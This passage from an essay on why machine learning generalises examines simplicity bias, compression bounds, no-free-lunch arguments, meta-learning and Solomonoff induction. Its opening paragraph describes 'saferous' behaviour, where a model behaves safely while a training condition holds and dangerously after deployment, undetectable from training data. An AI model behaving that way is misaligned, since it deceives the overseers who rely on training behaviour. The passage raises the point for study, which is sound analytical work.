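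Ebtekar and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in AI safety. Suppose some condition holds throughout a model's training but not after its release. They define "saferous" behaviour as safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every training example of safe behaviour is then also an example of saferous behaviour, so one cannot tell from the data alone which the model has learned.

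### A guarantee that does not assume a simple world

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theory avoids the language problem because it measures the simplicity of classes of hypotheses. Writing the same hypotheses in a different notation does not change which labellings they can produce, or therefore the VC dimension. Because the theory's guarantee holds for every data source, someone who chooses a small class need not believe that the truth is simple. They accept a narrower choice of hypotheses so that the training error is a reliable guide to the error on new data.

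This accounts for the small gap but not for low error, which depends on the user's choice of class. Structural risk minimisation (SRM) has the same limitation, because the user has to rank the classes by preference. Sterkenburg notes that the theory cannot justify putting low-degree polynomials before high-degree ones.

Networks that can fit random labels do not have a small class, so newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of individual models. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, these accounts share three steps:

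1. Training prefers some perfect fits to others, such as those with small weights or smooth outputs.
2. This preference is a preference for simplicity.
3. Simple models generalise well.

Mikhail Belkin, for example, describes choosing the smoothest function that fits the data as "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem supports the third step in general, and that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle. The theorem on benign overfitting in linear regression illustrates their point. It proves that the smallest perfect fit predicts well, but only if a few directions in the data carry the signal and very many others absorb the noise.

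Compression bounds seem to be a counterexample, because they apply to a single trained network. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to have short descriptions under the chosen prior, which depends on the problem. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) justify the assumption that they do by pointing to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets.

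This reply is correct about predicting success in advance, but it understates what a compression bound proves. We can measure the size of the compressed network after training. If it is 3,600 bits and there were 50,000 training images, the gap is at most 16 points whether or not the world is simple. We need to assume a simple world only to explain why such a short network could fit the images at all. Compression bounds therefore explain as much as the classical theory does. They account for a small gap, and together with a low training error they establish a low true risk, but they do not explain why the bias fits the world. SRM also relies on weights that the user fixes beforehand, so the old and new theories differ less sharply than Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest.

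### Three ways to justify the preference

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to explain why a preference for simple models might suit real problems, without endorsing any of them.

**The world is simple.** The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that nobody can ultimately justify this principle, but argues that inductive reasoning has to start from some such principle. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the assumption too strong to believe at this level of generality. They add that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that this is different from explaining the success. Something can be evidence for its own explanation without circularity, as a footprint is evidence of the visitor who left it. The greater difficulty is that "the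 world is simple" does not specify a language in which to measure simplicity.

**People make the data simple** by choosing what to photograph, how to frame it and which categories to use. Every CIFAR-10 picture, for example, belongs to exactly one of ten familiar classes. This explanation can hold even though the network receives only colour values and finds the patterns itself. It is weaker for language models, because their developers collect huge amounts of text that other people wrote for other purposes.

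**The preference for simple functions seems to suit some fields better than others.** Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that photographs of the real world have distinctive statistical regularities, including correlations among several pixels at once, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues studied untrained networks with random weights and found that the preference depends on components such as ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs, and is not inherent to neural networks. They later found that ReLU networks are nearly ideal for classifying images but less suitable for tasks such as learning from tables.

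Claims about particular fields are the easiest to test, but they do not provide a single principle for all fields. Each field needs its own explanation, and in some the structure that matters may have little to do with simplicity.

### Does compressible data explain success or restate it?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, defend a general preference for simplicity. They argue that real problems mostly produce compressible datasets, even though almost all possible datasets are incompressible, and that neural networks are biased towards the same kind of data. On this view, the no-free-lunch theorems are correct but have little bearing on practice, because they give datasets that hardly ever occur the same weight as common ones.

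The code lengths that Blier and Ollivier measured on CIFAR-10 support the claim about data. Their prequential code was about 121,000 bits shorter than a plain list of the labels. The probability that a code fixed beforehand would save this much on random labels is at most 2^−121,000. The conclusion hardly changes when we account for researchers having developed their networks partly by testing them on CIFAR-10. Even if they had chosen among 2^1,000 training procedures, the union bound would raise this limit only to 2^−120,000.

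Compression measured by a prequential code cannot explain why a network predicts well. The code is short only if the network predicts new labels well, so saying that the network compresses the labels only restates its success.

Goldblum and colleagues also have evidence that does more than restate success. They show that networks designed for images can compress datasets from seemingly unrelated fields, which does not follow from their success on images. They also find that language models are more likely to generate simple sequences than complex ones, even when their weights are random. This measures the models' bias without using their performance on test data. Wilson, a co-author, adds that this bias is stronger in larger language models.

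Of the accounts so far, this one comes closest to explaining the fit between the learner's bias and the world, because it examines both. It gives evidence that they match, but does not explain why, or show that they will match on a new kind of problem. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the findings, but ask in which language the data are simple, and why that language is the right one.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that learning can beat chance on average if problems with short programs have more weight than others. This weighting replaces the no-free-lunch theorem's assumption of equal weights with an assumption that favours simplicity.

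### Why earlier problems cannot supply the first bias

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that meta-learning, which is learning from earlier problems, cannot be the original source of a bias. A preference for simple rules therefore cannot originate in the success of such rules on earlier problems. Suppose someone has faced 1,000 problems and knows the complete solution to each. We can treat the whole series as one unknown function from a problem's number to its solution. The original counting argument then applies. For every possible solution to problem 1,001, the same number of series match the first 1,000 solutions and continue with that one.

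Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Each day has one number x, and a creature survives only if its function returns x. Suppose all functions are equally common at the start, and the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. Every survivor has been right three times, but only one in 19 will survive the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first.

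A very small initial bias changes this. Suppose one creature in a million computes f(x) = x and the others are spread evenly over all functions. After six days with six different numbers, about 98% of the survivors compute f(x) = x. Experience can therefore strengthen a weak bias quickly, but it cannot create one. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the first bias in nature may have come from chemistry, because molecules form simple computing mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

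### Solomonoff induction from a vantage point

Solomonoff induction starts with a preference for short programs. It considers every program that predicts a sequence one bit at a time, gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, and predicts with the weighted average. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defended it as an ideal form of inductive reasoning in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. Like any mixture code, it uses at most ℓ more bits on any sequence than a given ℓ-bit program does. Over a million outcomes, a 1,000-bit program can therefore beat it by at most 0.001 bits per outcome. The same guarantee is worthless for the three known values of f, because listing them takes only about 13 bits.

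The weights depend on the programming language, and Ebtekar and colleagues propose a way to choose it. They define a learner's "information vantage point" as everything the learner can consult, such as installed software and the internet. A program's length is then the number of bits needed to specify it given this information. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, takes over a million bits to write out, but a computer with internet access needs only a short command to download it. Ebtekar and colleagues describe favouring programs that are short by this measure as a preference for accessibility, and do not claim that accessible programs are simple in any absolute sense.

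Their main theorem compares the Solomonoff predictor with any rival program:

predictor's total loss − rival's total loss ≤ I + a constant.

Here I is the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not available from the vantage point. The proof has three steps.

1. Let A be the Solomonoff predictor's loss from the vantage point, and B its loss if it could also consult the rival's code. By definition, I = A − B.
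2. With that code available, "run the rival" is a short program and so has a large weight in the average. B is therefore at most the rival's loss plus a constant.
3. It follows that A minus the rival's loss is at most A − B plus a constant, which is I plus a constant.

Suppose the data are the results of next year's 1,000 matches between equally strong teams. A rival predictor with the results built in has no loss, and beats the Solomonoff predictor by about 1,000 bits, which is the amount of information about the results that it contains. A rival that instead contains a billion random bits unrelated to the matches has far longer code but gains nothing from those bits.

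A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain a better rival. On average, a program with r bits of new code, even one that can toss coins, produces a rival with at most about r bits of extra information about the data. If all physical processes are computable, as Ebtekar and colleagues assume, this also applies to human engineers. An engineer who only recombines accessible information therefore cannot expect to do much better than the Solomonoff predictor.

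The theorem shows that if the learner's bias fits the world badly, no realistic alternative would have been much better. It does not show that the bias fits the world. It also does not guarantee low error, because every accessible predictor may do badly, as with the match results, and it does not address the gap between training error and true risk.

A learner whose only computer automatically reverses the labels in the threshold example will do badly for a very long time if the truth is an ordinary threshold. The theorem allows this, because a program for the ordinary threshold would need about a million bits that the learner does not have. It shows that the learner could not have known better, but it does not explain why real learners succeed.

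The theorem also covers only log loss. If we count wrong guesses instead, there are sequences on which the Solomonoff predictor gets every bit wrong, while one of two constant strategies, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, would be right at least half the time.

### Does an incomputable ideal explain a finite learner?

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce another bit. Sven Neth describes the resulting problem in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). Defenders of the theory answer the objection about languages by saying that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run, and the objection about computability by proposing approximations that a computer can run. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour, so defenders cannot give both answers.

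Ebtekar and colleagues avoid half of this dilemma because they use the vantage point, rather than the long run, to settle the choice of language. Computability remains a problem, since their theorem holds for no predictor that a computer can run. For any such predictor, we can construct a sequence in which every bit is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. A rival that takes about as long to run can predict this sequence perfectly, and its lead grows without limit.

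Ebtekar and colleagues nevertheless suggest that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. They note that language models that write out intermediate steps are getting closer to being able to run any program, and they point to research on why random or small weights may favour simple functions. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network on sequences from randomly generated programs, so that it learned to approximate Solomonoff induction within its prompt. They caution that the training data alone cannot explain such a network's success on new sequences, because many functions would fit those data. The architecture and training method must supply a bias of their own, which they recommend measuring before training.

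An ideal can help explain a real system, as frictionless motion helps explain a sliding block, if we know roughly how far the system is from the ideal. For language models, nobody can measure this distance directly. Any good predictor we can build gives an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, apart from a constant, but no general method gives a useful lower limit. Inferring that a model is close to the ideal because it predicts well would again restate its success. Direct measurements of a network's bias avoid this circularity, but the most detailed ones so far, by Mingard and colleagues, come from networks with only seven yes-or-no inputs.
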